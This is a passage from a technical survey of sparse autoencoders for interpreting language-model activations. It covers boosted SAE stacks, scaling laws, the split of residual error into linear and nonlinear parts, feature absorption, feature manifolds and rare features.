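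The same result holds for almost any source with the same variance, so structured data don't need more bits than noise. But Venkataramanan and colleagues also cite Lapidoth's proof that a codebook of random Gaussian vectors can't beat the Gaussian limit on any such source, however structured it is, so an engineer has to fit the code to the data to do better.

Rate-distortion theory also explains the noise baseline of about 0.8% for the best of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Naming one of these directions takes 14 bits, and

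$$2^{-2\cdot 14/2304} \approx 0.992.$$

So 0.8% is also about the most that any 14-bit code could remove from Gaussian noise, even one designed for the purpose.

If part of an activation is indistinguishable from noise, we can still code it to any accuracy. Reducing a noise residual with 2,304 equally variable entries to a tenth of its squared length takes at least 3,800 bits per token, or about 270 choices from a dictionary of 16,384 directions. Reducing it to a hundredth takes twice as many bits. Reading all these choices would give a person an accurate reconstruction but teach them nothing general about the model, because the choices for one token would not help with the next.

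Interpretable stages are also codes, so the same minimum limits how short an accurate explanation of an activation can be. No corresponding theorem guarantees that a code people can read will come near that minimum.

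## How much each stage adds in language models

Progress can slow even when every stage is optimal, so the gain from each stage is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is the expanded SAE, which has the same size and L0 as the stack. Its expected performance depends on how much extra latents help without staging.

### What a wider dictionary buys

The standard measurements date from 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4. Their measure of error is equivalent to FVU. For $n$ latents with $k$ active per token, their fitted formula is

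$$\text{FVU}(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is a power law in the width of the dictionary. With 64 active latents ($k = 64$), each doubling of the width cuts this term by about 12%. The second term does not depend on the width, so widening the dictionary at a fixed $k$ cannot reduce the error below it. The formula holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of entries in the activation.

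This formula gives an FVU of 47% for an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active. Making the dictionary eight times wider lowers the FVU to 37%, and also making eight times as many latents active lowers it to 27%. An eight-stage stack normally makes both changes, so it should lower FVU substantially even if fitting residuals has no special advantage. About half of that improvement would come from the higher L0.

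These figures vary between models. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, and that error falls more slowly with SAE width for larger models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but improved the model's predictions.

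*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that a smooth scaling law does not imply that wider SAEs keep finding new features. In its model, each latent serves a single feature, and training divides a budget of $N$ latents among the features. If every feature is either on or off, and the $i$th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the best SAE gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and its loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

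A feature that varies along a curve, such as time of day, which lies on a circle, can use many more latents, because each extra latent improves the SAE's approximation of the curve. If the loss on such features falls like $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to feature $i$, and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the total loss still falls as the power law $N^{-\beta}$. But the number of features found grows only like $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up most of the latents, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

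Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre of the curve, which may be more realistic, the toy SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents early on. Later SAEs in a stack could still reduce the error in the same way, by approximating common features more finely without finding new ones.

### Eight boosted SAEs

Gadgil and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and GELU-1L, a one-layer model with 3 million parameters. They gave each first-stage SAE about 16,000 latents and chose its settings so that it explained close to 90% of the variance. They then trained seven more SAEs with the same settings, each on what the earlier ones had left unexplained. They repeated the procedure five times.

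Besides the expanded SAE, they compared the stack with "naive bagging", which trains eight SAEs on the original activations from different random starts and averages their outputs. None of these SAEs sees a residual. The average FVUs on new text were:

| Model | One SAE | Expanded SAE | Average of eight SAEs | Stack of eight SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 12.5% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
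| Gemma 2 2B | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

On Gemma, explained variance therefore rises from 0.920 with one SAE to 0.995 with eight, compared with 0.948 for the expanded SAE. The seven extra stages cut FVU by a factor of 16. If each removed the same share of what it received, that share would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.005}{0.080}\right)^{1/7} \approx 0.33,$$

or about a third. The same calculation gives 15% for GELU-1L and 42% for Pythia-160M. The Pythia figure is rough, because the margin of error on the stack's explained variance is as large as its FVU.

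Very different stacks can have the same average share. If Gemma's second SAE removed four fifths of the residual and the next six removed 18% each, the final FVU would be the same. The shares could also have fallen steadily, as they do for the ideal Gaussian code. An average of a third is therefore compatible both with the weak-learning condition and with a stack whose later SAEs remove smaller and smaller shares.

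Gadgil and colleagues stopped at eight SAEs because most of their measures were starting to plateau. But explained variance would appear to plateau even if every SAE removed the same share of the remaining variance. If that share were exactly a third, the second SAE would add 2.7 percentage points of explained variance and the eighth only about 0.2. Plotting FVU on a logarithmic scale against the number of SAEs would show whether the share is shrinking, because the line would flatten if it were and stay straight if the share were constant.

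The stack also preserved the models' behaviour very well, with loss recovered of 1.0000 on both Pythia-160M and Gemma, compared with 0.977 and 0.978 for one SAE. A score near 1 is normally weak evidence, because it is measured against deleting the activation, which does so much damage. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 0.982, but with its reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. A score that rounds to 1.0000 is much better. If deletion raises the loss by 10, for example, the stack's reconstruction raises it by at most 0.0005.

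The expanded SAEs recovered 0.978 of the loss on both models, hardly more than a single SAE. On Pythia-160M, the average of eight SAEs recovered more (0.983), even though its FVU was over five times as high as the expanded SAE's. A large improvement in reconstruction can therefore come with slightly worse recovery of the model's behaviour.

Gains were smaller on practical tasks. In one test on Gemma, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as the language of a document, from a single latent. The stack had a higher mean accuracy than the expanded SAE on all four data sets, but the average of eight SAEs beat the stack on three of them. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that later stages may learn latents too specific for any one of them to capture a broad concept.

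Training one SAE on Gemma took about 11 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The expanded SAE took two and a half days, and the stack took more than five days. The stack took 11 times as long as one SAE, rather than eight, partly because each new stage has to run all the earlier ones to compute the residual it trains on.

### How much of the gain comes from staging

On the two smaller models, the expanded SAE achieved most of the stack's reduction in FVU without using stages. The stack lowered FVU on GELU-1L by 8.6 percentage points, and the expanded SAE lowered it by 7.1. On Pythia-160M, the reductions were 9.2 and 8.1 points. The stack did much better than the expanded SAE only on Gemma, where the reductions were 7.5 and 2.8 points.

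Pythia's activations are also unusually easy for the stack to reconstruct. Each of the eight stages keeps up to 128 latents active, so the stack can use up to 1,024 latents per token to describe an activation with only 768 entries. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce such an activation exactly.

Near-perfect reconstruction on Pythia is no evidence that the residuals contain structure, because random directions would also do well. By a rough calculation, the best 128 of 16,128 random directions, suitably scaled, would remove about 56% of the squared length of a random vector with 768 entries. The average Pythia stage removed about 42% of its residual.

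Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries. A stage of random directions would need about 160 active latents per token to remove a third of a random vector of this size. If Gemma's later stages removed the same share with far fewer latents, they would be capturing more than chance patterns, unless the residual varies in only a small part of the space.

The comparison on Gemma has a different problem. Its expanded SAE seems unusually poor for an SAE of that kind. The average of eight ordinary SAEs had half its FVU, although none of them was trained on a residual and each had only an eighth as many latents.

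The stability scores also suggest that the expanded SAEs trained badly. Gadgil and colleagues compared each latent's direction with the most similar one in any of the other four runs. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity was 0.68 for the stack but only 0.20 for the expanded SAE. An equal number of random directions would score about 0.17, so many of the expanded SAE's latents may have stayed close to their random starting points. Alternatively, with so many latents active at once, very different dictionaries may be able to reconstruct the activations equally well. On Gemma, the scores were 0.58 for the stack and 0.27 for the expanded SAE.

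Wide SAEs are hard to train. Gao and colleagues found that without special precautions, up to 90% of the latents could stop activating, and that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. An SAE eight times as wide would need about 3.5 times as many tokens. Gadgil and colleagues trained each of the stack's eight SAEs separately on the same 800 million tokens they used for the expanded SAE. A fairer test would give the expanded SAE as much training time as the whole stack.

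The averaged SAEs also make it possible to estimate how much of a single SAE's error is due to chance. Gadgil and colleagues prove that averaging $J$ independently trained SAEs divides the variance between runs by $J$ and leaves the bias, the error they all share, unchanged. On Gemma, the mean squared error was 717 for one SAE and 234 for the average of eight. If $B$ is the bias and $V$ the variance,

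$$B + V = 717, \qquad B + \frac{V}{8} = 234,$$

which gives $V \approx 552$ and $B \approx 165$. So about three quarters of the first SAE's squared error on Gemma varies at random from one training run to the next. The corresponding share is 18% for GELU-1L and 29% for Pythia.

This suggests that some of the gain from stacking on Gemma comes from later SAEs correcting the first one's accidental mistakes. Such corrections improve the reconstruction but do not add features that other SAEs would have missed. They can't explain the whole gain, because even averaging infinitely many SAEs would leave an error of about 165, and the stack's error was 47. The later stages must therefore reproduce something that SAEs of the first stage's design consistently miss. Part of the remaining gain could be due to the stack's higher L0, so the results support a real but uncertain benefit from staging.

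### An extra stage for a new kind of text

A residual may also be large because the first SAE was trained on too little of a certain kind of text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) address this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. Their method, SAE Boost, freezes an SAE trained on general web text and trains a second one to predict the first's errors on text from a particular domain. The second SAE is small, with 1,024 latents, of which an average of five are active per token during training.

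This second SAE takes the original activation as its input, not the residual. It therefore resembles boosting in statistics, where each stage predicts the residual from other variables. Because both SAEs take the same input, together they are equivalent to one SAE with a wider dictionary, in which the old latents stay fixed while the new ones train. Unlike the stacks of Gadgil and colleagues, the combined encoder is no deeper than that of a single SAE.

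Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on chemistry texts, Russian texts and United Nations debates. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the results were:

| Domain | FVU before | FVU after | Share of the residual removed | L0 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 34% | 47, 52 |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 50% | 57, 62 |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 26% | 56, 61 |

The effect on the model's predictions also varied. With the reconstruction in place, prediction loss fell from 4.72 to 2.06 on Russian text, but only from 2.46 to 2.28 on the UN debates. For Llama 3.1 8B, the added SAE removed similar shares of the residual on chemistry and the UN debates but only 16% on Russian, where Llama's original SAE had done much better than Qwen's.

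Adding any one of these SAEs changed explained variance on general text by less than 1%. Adding all three to Qwen's SAE at once lowered it from about 0.72 to between 0.71 and 0.72. The added latents seem to stay mostly inactive outside their domains, but only after enough training. Adding SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by as much as 31%.

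Higher L0 alone probably doesn't explain these gains. In another test on the UN debates, allowing the second SAE 50 active latents instead of five lowered FVU only from 22.6% to 20.2%, a much smaller drop than the first five latents had produced.

The new training data matter more than the residual target. An alternative method adds 1,024 latents to the original SAE and trains only them on the new domain. It matched SAE Boost on UN debates and did slightly better on chemistry and Russian, though it used more active latents and did slightly worse on general text. Retraining the whole original SAE on each new domain lowered FVU much further, to between 15% and 17%, with an L0 of 50 and no extra latents. But explained variance on general text fell from 0.72 to between 0.45 and 0.52.

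An SAE of the original size can therefore represent most of what this residual contained, if it trains on the right text. The advantage of a separate stage is that researchers can add it without damaging an SAE they already use. This is useful for studying a particular domain, but it gives little information about how much a stack would explain if every stage trained on the same text.

### Reusing one dictionary

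Extra stages enlarge the dictionary, whereas the matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues searches the same dictionary repeatedly for each activation. Its encoder subtracts a learned offset from the activation, then runs matching pursuit on the result. If the encoder selects a direction more than once, it adds the strengths together. Training adjusts the dictionary by tracing the final reconstruction error back through all the steps (unrolling), so the directions can adapt to the order in which the encoder uses them, unlike those in ordinary matching pursuit with a fixed dictionary. The SAE has no separate encoder matrix, so it has about half as many parameters as a conventional one of the same width.

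The matching pursuit SAE allows a cleaner test of whether working from residuals helps, because it can be compared with conventional SAEs that have the same number of latents and the same L0. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, it explained more variance than conventional SAEs at similar L0 on four image models. Costa and colleagues also tested SAEs directly on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with ten latents active per image. The matching pursuit SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the four conventional designs levelled off.

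A likely reason is that an encoder working from the residual can choose between similar directions. A conventional encoder calculates the strength of every direction at once, so if two directions overlap heavily, an image containing one tends to activate both. In matching pursuit, subtracting the first direction also removes most of what the second would have explained. Its dictionaries contained more overlapping directions than conventional ones, but the directions active together on each input overlapped less. On MNIST, the early steps tended to select shapes like whole digits, and later steps added individual pen strokes.

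Evidence from language models is much more limited. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes a preliminary test on a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The experimenters trained the SAEs with an L0 of about 100, then varied how many latents each could use. Past 100 latents, the matching pursuit SAE's error kept falling, the original SAE design's error levelled off, and the TopK SAE's error rose sharply.

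More steps helped only after enough training. As the number of steps increased, the variety in the combinations of latents rose and then fell, which suggests that the later steps were increasingly redundant. It is unclear whether the advantage at equal L0 carries over to models such as Gemma 2 2B. If it does, that would support the view that a stack benefits from its deeper encoder as well as its extra latents.

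Later work has applied residual fitting across layers. Much of a transformer's activation at one layer carries over to the next, so SAEs trained separately on each layer use part of their capacity to relearn the same features. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one with a linear map plus a constant, then trains the later layer's SAE only on the prediction error. This residual consists mainly of what the intervening layers have changed, rather than what an earlier SAE failed to explain. To reconstruct the full activation, the method adds the prediction back to the SAE's output. This approach could make a set of SAEs covering a whole model less repetitive, but *ReSAE* doesn't test how far repeated stages can reduce the error at a single layer.

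## Whether the residual consists of features not yet found

A stack of boosted SAEs can reach a much lower reconstruction error than a single SAE, but the error alone doesn't show what the later stages are fitting. The most hopeful possibility is that the residual consists of ordinary features, each with its own direction, that the first SAE lacked the capacity to learn. It could also consist of structure that SAEs are poorly suited to represent, or of mistakes that the first SAE made.

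### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residuals of existing SAEs from the activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest. The resulting linear maps could serve as a dense channel beside an SAE.

The residual's squared length measures how badly the SAE reconstructed a token's activation. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of the variance in this number. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did much worse except in the first few layers.

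Missing features would explain this result. Suppose the features are perpendicular directions $y_i$ of length one, each either off or on with a fixed strength $s_i$, and the SAE reproduces all of them except a set $M$. The residual $r$ is then the sum of $s_i y_i$ over the features in $M$ that are on. A single fixed vector $p = \sum_{i \in M} s_i y_i$ predicts its squared length exactly, because

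$$p \cdot a = \sum_{i \in M,\ i \text{ on}} s_i^2 = \|r\|^2 .$$

Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would be only approximate. The test also can't rule out other explanations, because the length of an SAE's residual would also be predictable if the SAE made larger errors whenever certain features were active, including features it had learned.

Predicting the whole residual vector is harder. The linear maps' scores ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as SAEs became wider or used more latents per token. The maps predicted more than the length missing from these SAEs' output vectors, which are about 10% too short. A map that only restored this length could score well, but its predictions would be parallel to the activation, and the actual predictions had a cosine similarity with the activation of only about 0.5.

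In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that these scores are averages over the entries of the residual, whose variances may differ greatly. Suppose a residual had two entries with variances of 99 and 1, and the map predicted only the second, but perfectly. The average score would be 50%, but the map would have explained 1% of the total variance. Engels and colleagues say that about half of the residual is linearly predictable, but this may not be half of its variance.

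### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues divide the residual into the linear error, which the linear map predicts, and the nonlinear error, which is the rest. The nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the activations' variance left unexplained by the sum of the SAE's output and the linear prediction.

In the middle layers studied most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, and only the linear error shrank. The same was true of individual tokens. In other layers the nonlinear FVU fell slightly with width, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

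A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicts most of the variation in a larger SAE's squared error, though less well when the two SAEs differ greatly in size. Researchers can therefore predict which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct badly before training it.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted formula

$$\text{FVU}(n) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

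where $n$ is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. The narrower SAE's residual was about half linear and half nonlinear, so each half was worth roughly 15 or 16 points of FVU. If both trends continued indefinitely, widening the dictionary would eventually remove about 12 points, all of them linear error. About 3 points of linear error and all of the nonlinear error would remain. By this rough calculation, features that a wider SAE would find make up about 40% of the residual.

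An extrapolated error floor is weaker evidence than a measured one. Shi and colleagues also describe a control by Gao's group, who trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. Error fell with dictionary width $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.04}$ on the noise, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ on the real activations. At the slower rate, making a dictionary 64 times wider removes only 15% of the error. Error from a noise-like component could fall so slowly that it looks like a floor over the widths tested so far.

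### What the split can and cannot identify

Engels and colleagues propose a model to explain these trends. An activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that doesn't fit in a few dimensions. The SAE learns the most common features imperfectly, so its residual has three parts:

$$r = \text{missing features} + \text{dense component} + \text{errors the SAE introduces}.$$

The measured trends suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces. This interpretation is a hypothesis, and it assumes that no linear map can predict the errors the SAE introduces.

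They tested this interpretation on artificial activations with known contents. They used an SAE's outputs as the activations and passed them through the same SAE again. They switched off some latents to simulate missing features, added noise to the input to simulate the dense component, and added noise to the output to simulate the SAE's own errors. The method's estimates correlated closely with the true amounts of noise, at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced errors.

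When they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions instead, the method failed. Even without any noise, it reported nonlinear error, and the amount rose and then fell as they removed more features. A short calculation explains why. Let $p$ be the missing features' share of the variance, and suppose that missing and learned features are uncorrelated and both spread evenly over all dimensions. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then simply $pa$, and the share of the activation's variance left over is

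$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The part of the residual that counts as nonlinear rises to 25% of the total variance when half of the variance is missing, then falls again. At an FVU of 31%, more than two thirds of the residual would count as nonlinear, even though all of it would consist of missing features.

Only about half of the real SAE's residual was nonlinear, which suggests that its missing features overlap less with the learned ones than random directions would. Some missing features could still be in the nonlinear error. Shi and colleagues note that the split depends only on what a linear map can predict, and that neither part has to consist of interpretable features.

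If the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual have different contents, one should be easier for an SAE to fit. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from the 16,384-latent SAE. The new SAEs left about 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and about 59% for nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on auto-interpretability, averaged over 1,000 latents from each SAE. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error.

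These differences are all in the same direction, but they are small. An SAE could still remove about 41% of the nonlinear error, which suggests that this error contains something an SAE can express. Without a matching noise baseline, though, it is unclear how much of the 41% reflects real structure.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's output reduced prediction loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the linear error. A stack that found every missing feature but did not capture the nonlinear error would therefore still not fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

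### Why a stack can get below the floor

The roughly constant nonlinear error is compatible with the results for boosted SAEs, where the stack of eight on Gemma 2 2B left an FVU of only 0.5%. The error stays roughly constant when SAEs get wider at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises, and every stage of a stack adds active latents.

They also tried to lower the floor without raising L0, by replacing the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a method related to matching pursuit. This reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Poor encoding is therefore unlikely to cause most of the nonlinear error. The dictionary itself, or the limit on how many latents can be active, is a more likely cause.

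SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted somewhat more of the nonlinear error at layer 20. The activation at that layer is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of attention and an MLP. Reconstructions of these three terms each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50%, but this is partly circular, because the nonlinear error is defined as the activation minus that output and the linear error.

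More active latents can also reduce error without finding features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. SAEs that used matching pursuit reconstructed the benchmark's activations well but recovered the features poorly, because they exploited overlaps between features. Like matching pursuit, a stack's later stages work from residuals, so they could do the same.

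A fairer test of stacking would hold the total L0 fixed, for example by comparing one SAE that uses 64 latents per token with eight stages that use eight each. If the stack still had a lower nonlinear FVU, having more active latents could not be the reason.

### Which features a dictionary can leave out

Dorrell asks which features an optimal dictionary could leave in its residual. The analysis covers an idealised SAE with no limits on its encoder and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths. If the dictionary is optimal, no small change to the latents' strengths can lower the loss, and this restricts what the residual can contain.

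Consider a missing feature with direction $u$ and strength $s$, which has mean $\bar s$ and variance $\sigma^2$. An existing latent with direction $w$ could absorb some of this feature by becoming slightly stronger whenever the feature is on. That would reduce the reconstruction error if $w$ and $u$ point in similar directions, but it would cost extra activity on inputs where the latent used to be off. Writing $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ for the feature's lowest and highest strengths on those inputs, the feature can stay in the residual only if

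$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar s - s_{\max}}{\sigma^2} \;\le\; w\cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar s - s_{\min}}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the feature is on with strength 1 for 1% of tokens, independently of the latent, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The condition then allows any cosine similarity up to about 0.10. This is well above the 0.02 typical of random directions in 2,304 dimensions, so a rare, independent feature would usually meet the condition for most latents. An optimal dictionary of limited width could therefore leave out many ordinary features, which a second stage with new directions might find.

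The same condition explains why a "dog" latent has to absorb part of the "labrador" direction when "labrador" has no latent of its own. Every labrador is a dog, so the strength of "labrador" is always zero when the "dog" latent is off, and $s_{\min} = s_{\max} = 0$. The two limits are therefore equal, so $w \cdot u$ has to be exactly $\lambda\bar s/2\sigma^2$. Perpendicular directions don't satisfy this, because the "dog" latent can become a little stronger for labradors and a little weaker for other dogs without increasing total activity.

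Giving "labrador" its own latent doesn't solve the problem. Dorrell derives a similar condition for pairs of latents, and a pair also fails it if one latent is active only when the other is, unless their directions are identical. An optimal dictionary has to divide the hierarchy into categories that don't overlap, such as "labrador" and "dog, but not a labrador".

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow latents replace a broad one, and feature absorption occurs when the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Shi and colleagues give an example of absorption from earlier work by Chanin's group, in which a latent for words beginning with S does not activate on "short", and a separate latent for "short" supplies the missing information about the first letter.

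The penalty favors combining two features into one latent. If "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The residual is zero either way, so a second stage would have nothing to correct. A dictionary can therefore represent a feature badly without any effect on the residual.

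Dorrell tested these conditions on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, none of the roughly 14 million pairs of latents violated the pairwise condition. Violations appeared when the same SAE ran on code or on French and German Wikipedia, and the clearest violations of the residual condition came from code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so satisfying them doesn't mean an SAE has found the model's own features. They are more useful for detecting text that an SAE's dictionary doesn't suit.

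### New information or finer splits

Wider SAEs have lower error, but some of their extra latents only divide up what narrower SAEs already represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguish these latents from ones that add new information, using a method they call SAE stitching. They add a latent from a large SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

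Testing every combination would take too long, so they use a shortcut. A latent counts as new if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the small SAE (0.4 for Gemma 2 2B). An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the results for two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents:

| Latents of the larger SAE | Adding one lowers the error | Adding one raises the error |
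|---|---|---|
| New (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to existing ones (879) | 281 | 598 |

One new latent, which had no close counterpart in the small SAE, responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 new latents cut the small SAE's squared error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two SAEs' errors. So part of the small SAE's residual consisted of features it had missed.

Different random starts probably don't explain most of the new latents. Shi and colleagues report that Leask's group trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different starts, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other by the same 0.7 threshold.

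Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein" SAEs by collecting new latents from progressively wider SAEs and then retraining the directions. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But L0, the number of latents active per token, rose quickly. It was 110 for a Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. Much like a stack, the Frankenstein SAE gained new information but needed longer explanations.

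The similar latents mostly make the code sparser. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, with two active at a time. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations, with one active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty but adds no information. Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The direction for "Einstein", for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

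Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, the best dictionary has one for every direction in which activations lie from the decoder's constant offset, so each token needs at most one latent. For example, if two perpendicular latents reconstruct an activation with strengths 3 and 4, their total strength is 7. A new latent pointing at the activation would need a strength of only 5, so the penalty favours it.

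Such a dictionary would have low error and an L0 of at most 1, but it would be a lookup table of activations and would no longer represent the features those activations share. The argument depends on the sparsity penalty, so it doesn't apply directly to TopK SAEs. Still, an error that keeps falling as width increases is not, on its own, evidence that an SAE is finding more features.

### Features that form curves or surfaces

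In the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, a feature that varies along a curve or surface (a feature manifold) can take up many latents, each covering a small region, which leaves fewer latents for rarer features.

In toy experiments, the number of latents a feature could absorb depended on its shape. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions could absorb at least 10,000 latents, with the loss falling only as about $n^{-0.05}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which is probably more realistic, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

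They also looked for crowded latents in real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found few with nearly identical directions. This is some evidence against very fine tiling, but coarser tiling would not produce nearly identical directions. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle, for example, have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with their neighbours.

More direct evidence suggests that SAEs do spread manifolds over many latents. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, explained variance kept rising as they allowed more latents, even after the latents well outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had learned some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

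Manifolds could also account for some of the nonlinear error. On the time-of-day circle, for example, eight latents used one at a time leave 5% of the activation's squared length unexplained. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of this residual is 5% of the activation, which explains only about 5% of the residual's variance. The other 95% would count as nonlinear error, although the SAE has in a sense found the feature. More latents on the circle would shrink this error, so circles alone can't explain a nonlinear error that stays constant as the SAE gets wider. On surfaces with more dimensions, the error would shrink much more slowly as latents are added.

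### Rare features

If many features are too rare for a general SAE to learn, they could together make up a large part of the residual even though each contributes very little. The size of that part depends on $\alpha$, the exponent that sets how quickly feature frequencies fall in the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues. If $\alpha = 0.1$, features outside the 16,384 most common account for about 36% of all occurrences, and those outside the top million still account for 24%. If $\alpha = 0.5$, features outside the top 16,384 account for only 0.6%. Nobody knows the true value. Michaud and colleagues suggest a range of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models' performance improves with size, but they call the method highly speculative.

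Very large dictionaries certainly lack some features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

A stack may be an inefficient way to find rare features, because a rare feature has little effect on the average error at any stage if every stage trains on the same general text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) instead take a small sample of text from a subject, retrieve similar passages from a large general collection, and continue training an existing SAE on those passages.

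For physics, a sample of 9,200 tokens was used to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of training text. At equal L0, the specialised SAE trained on this text preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE that had the same starting point but continued training on the full collection. Its latents also promoted more of the rare words in physics papers. Retrieval by similarity of meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format.

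Muhamed and colleagues also tried an objective that stops common features from dominating training. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_i$, it minimises

$$\frac1t \log\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

When $t$ is near zero, this objective is close to the ordinary average loss. When $t$ is large, it approaches the largest loss in the batch, so training focuses on the examples the SAE reconstructs worst. They report that this improved the detection of rare concepts but reduced fine control over individual ones. A stack could use the same objective to focus later stages on the tokens that earlier stages reconstruct poorly, as AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples it misclassified.

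O'Neill and colleagues used the split between linear and nonlinear error to test whether specialised training finds missing features. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers alone, and compared them with Google's general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance at similar L0, and less of their residual was linearly predictable. Both results would be expected if part of the linear error consists of features that a general SAE leaves out. But the medical text had a very uniform format, which could also have made it easier to reconstruct.

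O'Neill and colleagues' findings on the nonlinear error are less clear. They describe the medical SAEs' nonlinear remainder as smaller but report a higher nonlinear FVU. They define this as a share of the activations' total variance, so a higher value should mean more nonlinear error.

### An experiment to separate missing features from artefacts

If a second-stage latent represents a feature of the language model that the first SAE missed, rather than an artefact of that SAE, then adding it to other SAEs that lack the feature should improve them too. Stitching, which has been used between SAEs of different sizes, could be extended to different stacks to test this.

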